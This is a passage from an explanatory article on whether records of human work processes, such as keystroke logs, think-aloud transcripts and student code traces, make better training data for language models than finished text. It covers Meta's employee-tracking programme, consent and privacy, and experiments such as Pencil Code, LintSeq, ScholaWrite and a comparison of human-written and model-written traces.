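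In May, protesters left flyers in several US offices that called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition against it, as The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported. More than 1,500 had signed by June, when Meta agreed to let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* (2026). The petition's supporters still wanted Meta to scrap the programme, and signatures later passed 1,800.

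The petition had warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure", and an engineer soon found that people throughout the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (2026) reports that the first fix didn't hold. Meta said it had no sign at that point that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

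Meta paused the programme on 22 June, though a source told Reuters that the software was still collecting data from some employees that afternoon (Quartz, 2026). Bosworth conceded to staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, according to WIRED's report *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* (2026).

In mid-September, Meta's programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and the company indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data it had already gathered, or whether it trained a model on any of it. So the largest known attempt to log office workers for AI training has produced no public evidence about whether such logs help.

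### Buying the work instead

According to Roytburg, OpenAI was asking contractors in January 2026 to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from their previous jobs. It made the requests through a data company called Handshake AI and told the contractors to remove confidential material first.

Buying old files from contractors avoids the need to watch anyone work, but the files are mostly finished work. A spreadsheet may preserve its formulas, which show how one number follows from another, but it usually won't contain the versions the analyst abandoned. Such files could help a model learn what professional work looks like, or give it realistic tasks to practise on, though they record little of how the work was done.

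Companies can also assign their own staff to produce training data. Meta did this too, and in June employees in its Applied AI team protested against being moved to such work. The title of Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* (2026) quotes their complaint. Expert records depend on experts who are willing to keep making them, as MIRI also found, and Meta's experience suggests that this remains a problem even when a company already employs the experts.

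### Whose consent?

Tian and colleagues showed their writers a consent form before the writing began and paid those who finished. The writers knew what the study was for, and the log covered one essay on an impersonal topic. Anyone who disliked the terms could close the page and lose little.

Employees are in a much weaker position because refusing may put their jobs at risk. RTÉ says the balance of power favours the employer, although workers can push back by using their rights together. Making a programme optional doesn't entirely solve this, since people may worry about how refusing looks to their manager, particularly during layoffs. According to Platformer, Meta couldn't run its programme in Europe because privacy law and worker protections there prevent this kind of tracking.

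An employee's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the record. A screenshot of a chat includes colleagues' messages. A journalist's log might contain the name of a confidential source, typed into the notes and deleted before publication. People often delete things because they don't want others to read them, so the material that appears in a process record but not in the finished text is also the most likely to be sensitive.

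Removing names reduces some of the privacy risk. Conijn and colleagues used sessions that a university writing tool had stored without identifying information. But typing rhythm varies enough between people that some security systems use it to check who is at the keyboard, so a detailed keystroke log may still identify its writer. Dropping the exact times would reduce the risk, but it would also remove the pauses that make keystroke logs interesting.

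Filtering out sensitive tasks can also bias the training data. Meta's 30-minute pause let employees hide a tax form, but they could also have used it while handling a difficult personnel decision or a legal problem. If people reliably pause the log for such work, a model will learn mainly from the routine parts of their jobs. A voluntary programme adds another bias, because the people who agree to take part may not work like those who refuse.

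### Working while watched

People may also work differently when they know someone is recording them. Tian and colleagues describe their logger as unobtrusive, meaning it didn't interrupt the writing, but the writers knew about it. A journalist who knew an editor could read every deleted sentence might think "The tunnel has emptied the old bridge" but never type it, so the log would begin with the second, more careful version.

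The design of a task can have a similar effect. KLiCKe's warning after two minutes without activity gave writers a reason to keep typing when they might have stopped to think. The page also disabled the submit button until the half hour was up, so writers who finished early had to wait. Some pauses and late changes in the logs may reflect these rules more than the writers' normal habits.

Paying people for records gives them more reason to fake them. Tian and colleagues found that about 32% of the essays they collected were plagiarised, and they removed these along with sessions in which a writer appeared to have pasted in substantial text. They collected the essays in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A paid writer today could ask a chatbot for an essay and retype it with a few deliberate corrections, producing a log of thousands of real keystrokes that reflects almost none of the writer's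 own thinking.

Honest workers are changing their habits too, by handing more of their work to agents. In the memo that explained Meta's programme, Bosworth looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. If a journalist at such a company asks an agent to draft the sentence about the bridge, the journalist's log will contain the request, a pause for reading and perhaps one corrected word. Any search for the traffic counts will be in the agent's records.

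## How truthfully the records show the thinking

A process record may be only another product, even when a person does all the work. The journalist composed the spoken remark "that's too strong, let me find the counts" just as they composed the sentence about the bridge. Psychologists were debating whether such remarks reveal the thinking behind a decision long before anyone wanted to use them as training data.

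### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all of them said no.

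Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why" questions by judging which causes are plausible. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for preferring it, unlike its place on a table. In several experiments, outsiders who had read only a description of the experiment predicted much the same effects that participants reported, including the wrong ones. Taking part therefore seemed to give people no special knowledge of the causes. On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other plausible causes compete with it. A delay before the question makes errors more likely because people may forget the real cause.

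They conceded that their experiments did not show that people could never be accurate. They had asked their questions seconds or minutes after each choice, never during one. They also accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they plan to do, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking.

### Speaking during the task

Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) with a model of how people produce verbal reports. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, and thinking aloud puts some of them into words. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might say "315" and later "765", because those results pass through short-term memory. But they can't say how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because long-term memory supplies the answer in a single step.

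The model implies that a trustworthy report requires people to speak during the task or immediately afterwards, and to say what they are thinking without trying to explain it. Asking people for reasons makes them look for things they would not otherwise have thought about, which can change their thinking. Reports will be incomplete even under these conditions, because practised skills bypass short-term memory and people tend to stop talking when a task becomes very demanding.

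Ericsson and Simon argued that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions that did not meet these conditions. People could not have answered some of the questions from memory, such as why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, or how they would have reacted if the experiment had been different.

Both sides also cited a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, and Nisbett and Wilson stress that some people credited a different hint that was useless. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the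 real hint. The people who didn't report it had experienced the solution as coming all at once, so the hint may have held their attention too briefly for them to remember it.

The evidence for statements made during a task is better. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because one is mainly about causes and the other about what people attend to. A shopper thinking aloud about the stockings would probably have discussed the weave. The transcript could be an accurate record of those thoughts and still omit the effect of the stockings' position. Similarly, the journalist's question about the closed lane is good evidence that the journalist had the doubt. We can reasonably infer that the doubt led the journalist to weaken the claim, but the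 question doesn't show this directly.

### The Game of 24

Ostrovsky, Ungermann and Donkin (2025), in *Using machine learning to automate the collection, transcription, and analysis*, write that many experimental psychologists distrust verbal reports because people lack perfect insight into their own reasons and because somebody has to interpret what they said. Language models have made the second problem much easier to deal with.

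Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software checked for speech every 20 seconds and prompted anyone who had gone quiet. One model transcribed the recordings, and another turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers still available, and each arrow is an operation the player considered.

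Suppose a player with 2, 4, 6 and 8 says "six fours are 24, but that leaves the 8 and the 2. Eight fours are 32, minus 6 is 26, minus 2 is 24". The graph for this invented player has two branches:

{2, 4, 6, 8} → {2, 8, 24}

{2, 4, 6, 8} → {2, 6, 32} → {2, 26} → {24}

A written solution would contain only the second branch.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, taking more than eight hours each on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the human ones somewhat less than the two people's graphs agreed with each other. A larger problem was that about a fifth of the 6,400 recorded attempts contained nothing relevant to the game. After all exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained.

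Another 60 people played without instructions to talk. They solved the same problems 53% of the time, against 49% for those thinking aloud, a difference that could be due to chance. The talkers were also slower, averaging 125 seconds per problem against 118. But the two groups found much the same problems hard, which fits Ericsson and Simon's prediction that talking slows people down without changing the course of their thinking.

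This comparison can't show whether the talkers voiced everything they considered. Among people who failed a problem that required division, 47% never tried dividing, according to their graphs. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that many of them didn't consider it, but some may have considered it silently. The graphs also have no place for a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here", though a developer may want a model to learn hunches like that.

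### Predicting choices from transcripts

Another way to test a transcript is to see whether it predicts what the person does next. In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025) paired 44,038 transcripts with choices between gambles. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than neural networks and classic theories of decision-making did.

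The same researchers reported prediction accuracy for two experiments in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024). In the smaller one, 72 students spoke their thoughts aloud before each of 19 choices. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices with the transcripts and 51.1% without them, about the same as a coin toss. In the larger one, with 468 participants, a Llama 2 model reached 69.4% after fine-tuning on a twentieth of the training data.

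Part of this success may be trivial. Someone who says "I'll take the safe one" and then takes it has announced a choice without revealing how they made it. The 2024 report doesn't mention removing such announcements.

Explanations written afterwards can match choices at least as well. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, such as a 0.1% chance of €6,000 or a 0.2% chance of €3,000, and then write down how and why they had chosen. A language model compared each explanation with a list of 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the larger prize. The reasons it identified pointed to the person's choice about 95% of the time. But the participants already knew what they had chosen, and Nisbett and Wilson would also expect them to give reasons that fitted, so a close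 match with behaviour is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

A better test is to compare transcripts with a process that the experimenters already know something about. In *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They could weigh each option as a whole, or compare the two amounts and the two delays separately. When the researchers gave instructions that changed people's strategies, language models could detect the change from the transcripts. This is encouraging, although participants may have echoed the instructions while they talked.

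Transcripts can also help to distinguish processes that lead to the same choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs to imitate how each of 72 people chose between gambles. Some programs combined each gamble's prizes and probabilities into a single value, while others followed if-then rules. When the model was given transcripts, its programs predicted unseen choices better on average, although predictions improved for only about 60% of people. For 69% of people, the best program found with transcripts was of a different type from the best one found without them. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the model can propose different programs each time it runs.

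All of these tasks are short problems with a few possible moves. Writing may be harder to record this way, because the writer has to find words for the text and the commentary at the same time.

### Inferring thoughts from keystrokes

A keystroke log doesn't depend on anyone's memory or self-knowledge, but the reader has to work out why the writer did each thing. The log rules out many processes that could have produced the finished text, but several usually remain possible.

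How much a log reveals about a thought depends on whether different thoughts lead to different keystrokes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the journalists who stop typing for four minutes are looking something up and half are on the phone. When they return, 80% of the first group type a new figure, compared with 10% of the second. If the log contains a pause and then a new figure, the chance that the journalist looked something up is:

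(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

The deleted question about the lane is harder to interpret. A journalist who remembered that the lane had been closed would probably delete the question and weaken the claim about the tunnel, but one who couldn't remember and wanted to be careful would probably do the same. If both are equally likely to make these edits, the log is no evidence of whether the journalist remembered.

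This problem probably helps explain why Conijn and colleagues' annotators had an agreement of only 0.22 on changes of meaning. Speech seems to make intentions easier to judge. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) matched students' speech to their time-stamped actions in a chemistry tutoring program. Two coders labelled the remarks with categories such as planning and realising an error, and their agreement ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and coders can agree and still be wrong about what a student was thinking.

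### What a model would learn to imitate

The table ranks the records by how directly they bear on thought. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Record | Evidence about thought | What a model imitating it would learn to write |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud protocol | What the person was attending to, without the practised steps | Fragments, false starts and unexplained jumps |
| Recall immediately afterwards | Mostly memory, with some inference | A short account with plausible repairs |
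| Keystroke log | Exact actions, and any thoughts the writer typed | Drafting, pausing and deleting, mostly without reasons |
| Revision history | Changes that survived until the next save | A series of improving drafts |
| Explanation given later | The person's theory about their own behaviour | Sensible reasons for a decision already made |
| Reconstructed thoughts | None beyond what the finished text implies | Reasons that suit the text, whether or not the author had them |

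Explanations written afterwards are less reliable than revision histories, because a saved draft at least proves that a change took place. If outsiders can guess the same reasons that the person who made the choice gives, the explanation is not much better than a reconstructed thought and carries the same risk of rationalisation.

Even a think-aloud transcript is likely to leave out much of an expert's expertise, because more of people's work becomes automatic as they gain skill. Ericsson and Simon mention chess grandmasters, who often don't voice the information that leads them straight to a move. A model trained on their transcripts would get the move without that information, much as it does from finished text. Since people also fall silent when a task overloads them, the fullest transcripts should come from people working on problems they find difficult but manageable.

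Prompting alone doesn't make models write like these transcripts. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 to continue the thoughts of students solving chemistry problems, and compared the results with 630 real remarks by ten students. The model's versions were much longer and followed more smoothly from what came before. Where one student said only "Two atoms", the model worked through the whole problem step by step. Borchers and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on polished expert solutions, and think realistic imitation will probably require fine-tuning on real think-aloud data.

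Such fine-tuning might well teach a model to write "Two atoms" in the right place. But students speak in fragments partly because they can hold only a few things in mind, and a model doesn't share that limit. It could reproduce a student's hesitations while reaching its answer another way. Training on a truthful record of human thinking would therefore not guarantee that the model's stated reasoning was faithful.

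## Whether real process records beat finished text in training

The most direct test of process records is to train one copy of a model on the records and another on the resulting finished work, and see which does better. Gandhi and colleagues ran this test on Countdown with program-generated searches. Hardly anyone has run it with records of people at work, and the largest attempt used the work of students learning to program.

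### Students' programs

On Pencil Code, students write short programs that, for example, move a "turtle" around the screen to draw a picture. Each time a student ran a program, the site received a copy of the code. Ross and Srivastava turned these copies into traces, each of which is the series of programs one student ran under one title, such as "snowman", from first attempt to last. The 3.8 million traces come from more than a million accounts between 2015 and 2024.

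Ross and Srivastava trained several versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. One version was trained on whole traces and another on only the final program in each trace. A third was trained on synthetic traces, which were constructed as if the student had written the final program one instruction at a time without deleting anything. Because a whole trace contains much more text than its final program, they also trained versions on smaller sets of traces with as many tokens as the set of final programs.

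The models then wrote programs for a given student and title, and Ross and Srivastava compared the results with what that student had written. Their main measure was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of tokens two texts share. Suppose a student wrote "pen red, fd 100, rt 90" (draw in red, go forward 100 steps, turn right 90 degrees) and a model wrote "pen red, fd 100, rt 45". Five of the model's six tokens match, as do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. The average of these four fractions is 0.76.

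They repeated the main comparison with OLMo-2, a model with a billion parameters.

| Test | Trained on final programs | Trained on real traces, same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar student and familiar title, in a new combination | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, familiar title | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Familiar student, new title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

The model trained on traces did better on all three tests, even though its training data covered fewer finished programs. But for familiar titles, the gaps are not much larger than each score's margin of error, about 0.013. The gap is clearer for new titles, but both models did badly on them, probably because a title such as "somethingforclass" doesn't indicate what the program does. With GPT-2, training on traces and on final programs gave similar scores for familiar students and titles. Ross and Srivastava suggest that the advantage of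 traces grows with model size, but two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

The results for diversity were more consistent. When the models wrote several programs for the same student and title, the trace model's programs varied more than those from the other two, even when the amount of training text was equal. This variety could help a developer who plans to train the model further with rewards. Qin and colleagues found on Countdown that extra attempts help little when they are all alike.

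The trace model also learned to backtrack more on the assignments where real students did, especially on common ones. Ross and Srivastava counted an edit as backtracking if it moved the program further from its final version, as when a student deletes a circle that the finished snowman will need. The synthetic model had no way to learn this pattern because it had been trained only on additions.

Simple classifiers trained on the trace model's activations predicted better than chance whether a student would later backtrack and how many more attempts the student would make. Each model had also learned a set of numbers to represent each student. The trace model's numbers predicted students' habits better than the final-program model's did, even for some habits visible in finished programs, such as how often a student uses a certain command. A single trace from a new student improved the model's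 predictions for that student, and the improvement levelled off after about four traces.

### Resembling students and writing good programs

Most of these measures score a model on how closely it resembles a student. A beginner might draw a square by writing "fd 100, rt 90" four times. A model that draws the same square with a loop has arguably written a better program, but it will get a lower BLEU score than one that copies the student's program exactly, bugs included. This suits Ross and Srivastava, who wanted to model learners so that software could help them. But a gain from 0.262 to 0.284 doesn't mean that the model became a better programmer.

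Their test of error recovery comes closest to measuring ability. They took programs that had failed to run, written by students not in the training data, and had the models continue from there. One program failed because it used an undefined colour, "babyblue". In 60% to 64% of cases, the trace model reached a program that ran, compared with 39% to 45% for the synthetic model.

That comparison was a little unfair, since the synthetic model had learned only to add lines and so was unlikely to remove a bad one. Ross and Srivastava therefore trained another model on synthetic traces that added and deleted lines anywhere in the program. It succeeded only 40% to 41% of the time. They think this is because random edits treat all lines alike, whereas students get some kinds of line wrong much more often than others. Crude artificial mistakes had worked nearly as well as carefully designed ones in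 Ye and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but real programs probably go wrong in more varied ways, which would make real records of repairs more valuable.

Ross and Srivastava also replaced the numbers representing the struggling student with those of a strong student who rarely backtracked. The trace model then produced working programs more often, but they looked less like the program the student eventually wrote. So resembling the student and getting the code to run can conflict.

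The recovery test compared real edits with artificial ones. It did not include the model trained on final programs, so it provides no direct evidence about training on finished work. Also, a program can run and still draw the wrong picture.

### Edits that nobody made

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, tested whether models wrote correct code, but trained them on edits that no programmer had made. They considered commits, but objected that commits show how often programmers save their code, which may differ from how they write it or think about it.

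The LintSeq method starts with a finished program and deletes a random line. It then checks the remaining code with a linter, a tool that finds errors in code without running it. If the deletion caused new errors, LintSeq also removes the affected lines. It repeats this process until no code is left. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that build the program.

For example, a program might set a price in its first line, calculate the tax on that price in the second, and print the total in the third. If LintSeq deletes the first line, the other two refer to a price that no longer exists, so it deletes them in the same step. If it deletes the third line first, the other two still work, and the reversed sequence adds the printing last. The same program can therefore yield several sequences.

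Piterbarg and colleagues applied this to about 88,900 programs with instructions, making five sequences from each. They then fine-tuned pairs of models for the same number of steps, one on the original programs and the other on the edits. The table shows the share of problems their two smallest models solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Trained on finished programs | Trained on synthetic edits |
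|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 1 | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| 150 million parameters | 10 | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| 400 million parameters | 1 | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| 400 million parameters | 10 | 18.5% | 20.9% |

The gains on a single attempt are mostly within the margin of error, but the gains on ten attempts are more reliable. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the larger model's score with ten attempts rose from 22.2% to 29.9%. Piterbarg and colleagues also tested models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters. After training on edits, these models' first attempts were as good or better, and the advantage grew with more attempts because the programs were more varied. Without the linter, the programs got worse.

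A program derives LintSeq's edits entirely from the finished code, so they contain no information about how anyone wrote it, and no mistakes or changes of plan. The benefit must come from the form of the data, either because code is easier for a model to generate in small, coherent pieces or because the model trains on each program in five different orders. Real traces share some of these advantages, so an experiment that compares them only with finished programs can't separate the effect of form from the value of the human record, which is why Ross and Srivastava's synthetic models are useful.

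The same idea has had mixed results with prose. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models to write by inserting words, moving a cursor and deleting. A program generated the training data by choosing an order in which someone could have written each text, and Diab points out that these are not recorded human keystrokes. When the models continued a text, two of three AI judges preferred an ordinary model of the same size. The third slightly preferred the smaller version of Reviser.

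Diab also had a program insert wrong words into some of the training data and immediately delete them. When a model trained on this data accidentally repeated a word, it then deleted the repeat about 86% of the time. But it rarely caught a wrong word that sounded plausible, which is the kind of mistake a writer most needs help with.

Reviser did better at editing existing drafts. One version learned from pairs of texts before and after revision, some of them by people, and made its changes with the cursor. The ordinary model learned from the same pairs but rewrote the whole text each time. Reviser scored 7.2 points higher at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger on SARI, which compares a system's edits with reference edits and is scored out of 100. It also took a third as many steps. The ordinary model was better at correcting grammar.

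### Keystrokes from five papers

*ScholaWrite* is the main experiment on real keystrokes from prose. Ten graduate students in computer science installed a browser extension that recorded about 62,000 text changes over four months as they worked on five papers in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific writing. Two members of the research team labelled each change with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity.

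The researchers first tested whether a model could predict from an unfinished text what the author intended to do next. They measured this with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to common intentions. After training on the keystrokes, the score of BERT, a small model often used for classification, rose from 0.04 to 0.64. The much larger Llama-8B only improved from 0.12 to 0.13. The researchers think they undertrained Llama, since it went through the data once and BERT went through it ten times.

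BERT's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because 57.4% of all the changes have the same label, text production. Imagine a program that always guesses that label. It is right 57.4% of the time and catches every case of text production, so on a test set with the same mix of labels its F1 score for that label is:

2 × 0.574 × 1 / (0.574 + 1) = 0.73

It gets zero for the other 14 labels, and the weighted score is:

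0.574 × 0.73 = 0.42

A program that ignores the text would therefore score far higher than BERT did before training or Llama did after it. BERT's score after training, 0.64, is higher than that program's. But the researchers split the changes into training and test data at random, so a test item often comes from the same sentence as several training items, recorded seconds earlier or later. BERT could therefore score well by recognising the passage, and it would probably score lower on a paper that was not in the training data.

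In a second experiment, Llama started with the abstract of an award-winning paper, predicted an intention, revised the text to match, and repeated these two steps 100 times. Three graduate students, all native English speakers, compared the results from Llama with and without training on keystrokes. The table gives averages over four abstracts.

| Measure | Trained on keystrokes | Not trained on keystrokes |
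|---|---|---|
| Different intentions used, out of 15 | 9.75 | 6.75 |
| Revisions that matched the intention, out of 100 | 16.2 | 38.4 |
| Judges who preferred its fluency | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Judges who preferred its coherence | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Judges who found its process more human-like | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Judges who found the final text relevant to the abstract | 1.75 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The trained model switched between drafting and revising more often, as the students had done, while the other model tended to stay in one kind of activity. But the judges all agreed that the trained model's writing was worse on all four abstracts. It once wrote "offering teachpreviously trained to a load more related information", and it once deleted the abstract when it was supposed to generate ideas.

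The researchers blame the way they presented the data. Each training example contained a single change without the changes before and after it, so the model had little chance to learn how one edit leads to another. There may also be a simpler cause. The extension recorded the text after each key press, when the writer is usually in the middle of a word, so a model that imitates these records faithfully will learn to leave words and sentences unfinished.

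The version of *ScholaWrite* published at a leading language-technology conference in July 2026 reports the same votes from the judges and acknowledges that the quality of the text is still limited. It also describes the trained model as closer to human writing behaviour, based on the pattern of switching. But when the judges were asked which model's whole process looked more human, they chose the other model every time.

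The new version adds a result for GPT-5, which scored 0.41 at predicting intentions without training on the keystrokes. This is much better than GPT-4o's 0.08 in the earlier version, but no better than always guessing "text production".

It also adds a test in which Llama got the text before a change, along with the author's intention, and had to produce the text after the change. Training raised the character-level similarity between Llama's version and the author's from 0.64 to 0.98. But most changes are tiny. In one example, an author corrects "expct" to "aspect" in a fragment of about 40 characters, so a model that copied the fragment unchanged would already be about 93% right. The trained model may mainly have learned to leave the rest of the text alone, which is useful in an editing assistant but isn't evidence that the model writes better.

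*ScholaWrite* also lacks the most important comparison, between a model trained on keystrokes and one trained on the five finished papers. It instead compares the keystroke model with one that had no extra training. Even if the judges had preferred the keystroke model, it would have been unclear whether the keystrokes were responsible or whether any academic text would have worked as well.

### Showing a model the log

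Two studies from 2025 included keystroke logs in the prompt of a model that was commenting on students' essays. The model's parameters did not change, so the studies tested whether an existing model can make sense of a record, not whether training on many records would improve its own work.

In the smaller study, *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (Zafar, Minhas and colleagues, 2025), 20 students wrote for 20 minutes. Google's Gemini then commented on each essay, using the final text, keystroke logs and a copy saved every three minutes. The 18 students who answered the survey rated its advice on language 4.7 out of 5 on average, and its understanding of their thinking during revision 3.9. They saw no comments based on the essay alone, so the ratings can't show that the logs helped. Ten of the 18 were uneasy that Gemini brought up mistakes they had already corrected. People who know they are being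 recorded have one more reason to write differently if a model can criticize words they deleted.

In *Can You See Me Think?* (Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas, 2025), Gemini marked 52 essays twice, once from the final text alone and once with the logs and saved copies as well. Of the four scores it gave each essay, only the organisation score changed by a statistically significant amount, an average of half a point. The paper is inconsistent about whether that score went up or down.

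The comments differed more clearly. Twelve of the 52 comments written with the logs mentioned how the student had revised, and none of the others did. This is unsurprising because the prompt that came with the logs also told Gemini to consider the student's revisions. The researchers checked some of these remarks against the logs and found that the pauses and deletions Gemini described had happened. Models can evidently read such records well enough to describe them, at least for short essays.

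### The missing comparison

A convincing test of whether records of human work make models better would use real records, compare them with finished versions of the same work, and measure the quality of the model's output, but none of the training experiments does all three.

| Experiment | Real records | Compared with training on finished work | Measured the quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
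| Pencil Code | Yes | Yes | Only whether repaired programs ran, and not against the model trained on finished work |
| *ScholaWrite* | Yes | No | Yes |
| LintSeq | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviser, continuing a text | No | Yes | Yes |

Models trained on real records have learned to predict how a particular group of people works. A model trained on students' traces backtracks where students do and is better at getting broken programs to run than one trained on invented edits. A model trained on academics' keystrokes can make a fair guess at what an author will do next in a familiar paper. Nobody has yet shown that such training improves a model's prose.

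The failure of *ScholaWrite*'s model is weak evidence against keystrokes in general, because the dataset is so small. It records about 119,000 added words and 63,000 deleted ones, so it contains about as much new text as one long novel. A larger dataset might fix the problem, but so might better examples. Liu and colleagues did improve a model's writing with 3,000 model-written examples, each containing a complete draft and its revision. Grouping *ScholaWrite*'s keystrokes into whole sentences or sessions would be an easy experiment, since the data already exists.

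Revision histories are the most obvious source of more data. There would be enough of them to train one model on the successive versions and another on the final ones. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the uses of revision histories.

More keystroke data of the same kind might not include enough of the decisions that matter most. The journalist who wrote about the bridge, for example, changed the sentence after checking the evidence. *ScholaWrite* labels such edits "scientific accuracy", a category that covers corrections to numbers and other evidence. Only 443 of the 62,000 changes have this label. They come from about 20 separate stretches of work, and 307 of them are from a single paper.

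## Whether human traces teach better than model-written ones

Developers can fine-tune a model on reasoning traces written by people or by another model. Model-written traces are far cheaper, and in the comparisons so far they have also raised test scores more. But none of these comparisons used a true record of a person thinking, and developers may care about more than test scores.

### Fifty problems solved by people and by a model

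Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing human and model-written traces directly in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, write 512 solutions to each of 50 hard problems from a mathematics forum. They kept one correct solution per problem and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the same family, on some or all of those solutions.

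They also recruited former competition contestants, who were by then students, professors and engineers, to solve the same 50 problems. They asked the recruits to describe their thinking in great detail and told them not to copy the style of reasoning models.

The test consisted of 256 problems from American contests, and each model attempted every problem 64 times. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the accuracy of the most common answer. The first row shows results for a model more than twice as large that doesn't reason at length.

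| Model and training data | Single attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, for comparison | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 20 traces from QwQ | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 50 traces from QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Second version | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Third version | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |

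Training on twenty traces from QwQ was enough to raise the smaller model above the larger one, while training on the human solutions left it well below the larger one on single attempts. The gap is narrower when models are scored on their most common answer, because the human-trained models' wrong answers varied. If a model gives the right answer in 6 of 64 attempts and no wrong answer more than 5 times, its accuracy on a single attempt is 9%, but its most common answer is right.

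Each new version of the human solutions was meant to close the gap, but none helped. The second divided the solutions into labelled stages and marked obstacles with "But wait...". The third added simple special cases near the start, as a teacher might, and the fourth put the steps in the order in which someone could have discovered them.

Length, stock phrases and correct answers don't explain the difference. The human solutions were about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens long, and shorter QwQ traces, averaging 2,400 tokens, still produced a score of 19.7% on single attempts. Removing the ten most common stock phrases, such as "but wait", from QwQ's traces barely changed the result, and 50 QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as the correct ones.

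Du and colleagues suspect that the contestants' styles varied too much for a model to learn from so few examples. When they had a model edit the fourth version, accuracy on single attempts rose to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another. This fits their explanation, but the editor also belonged to the Qwen family, so its edits may have helped by making the text more like the student model's own writing. Training on solutions by a single contestant would have tested their explanation more directly.

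The fourth version also exposed a limit of the whole comparison. The researchers had noticed that contestants usually solved a problem informally and wrote it up afterwards, often stating a conclusion before the steps that led to it. The human solutions were therefore reconstructions, and nobody had recorded the contestants' thinking while they were still stuck. The result is good evidence that an expert's detailed write-up can't replace a reasoning model's trace, at least for this base model and this number of examples. Two smaller Qwen models did not benefit from QwQ's traces either.

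### Closeness to the model's own writing

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Shape of Thought*: models learn more easily from text that resembles what they would have written anyway. The researchers fine-tuned small models on either the human solutions that come with standard problem sets or traces written by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. One set of traces ended in right answers and another in wrong ones. MBPP, in the table, is the set of Python exercises used to test LintSeq.

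| Student model and test | Human solutions | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% |

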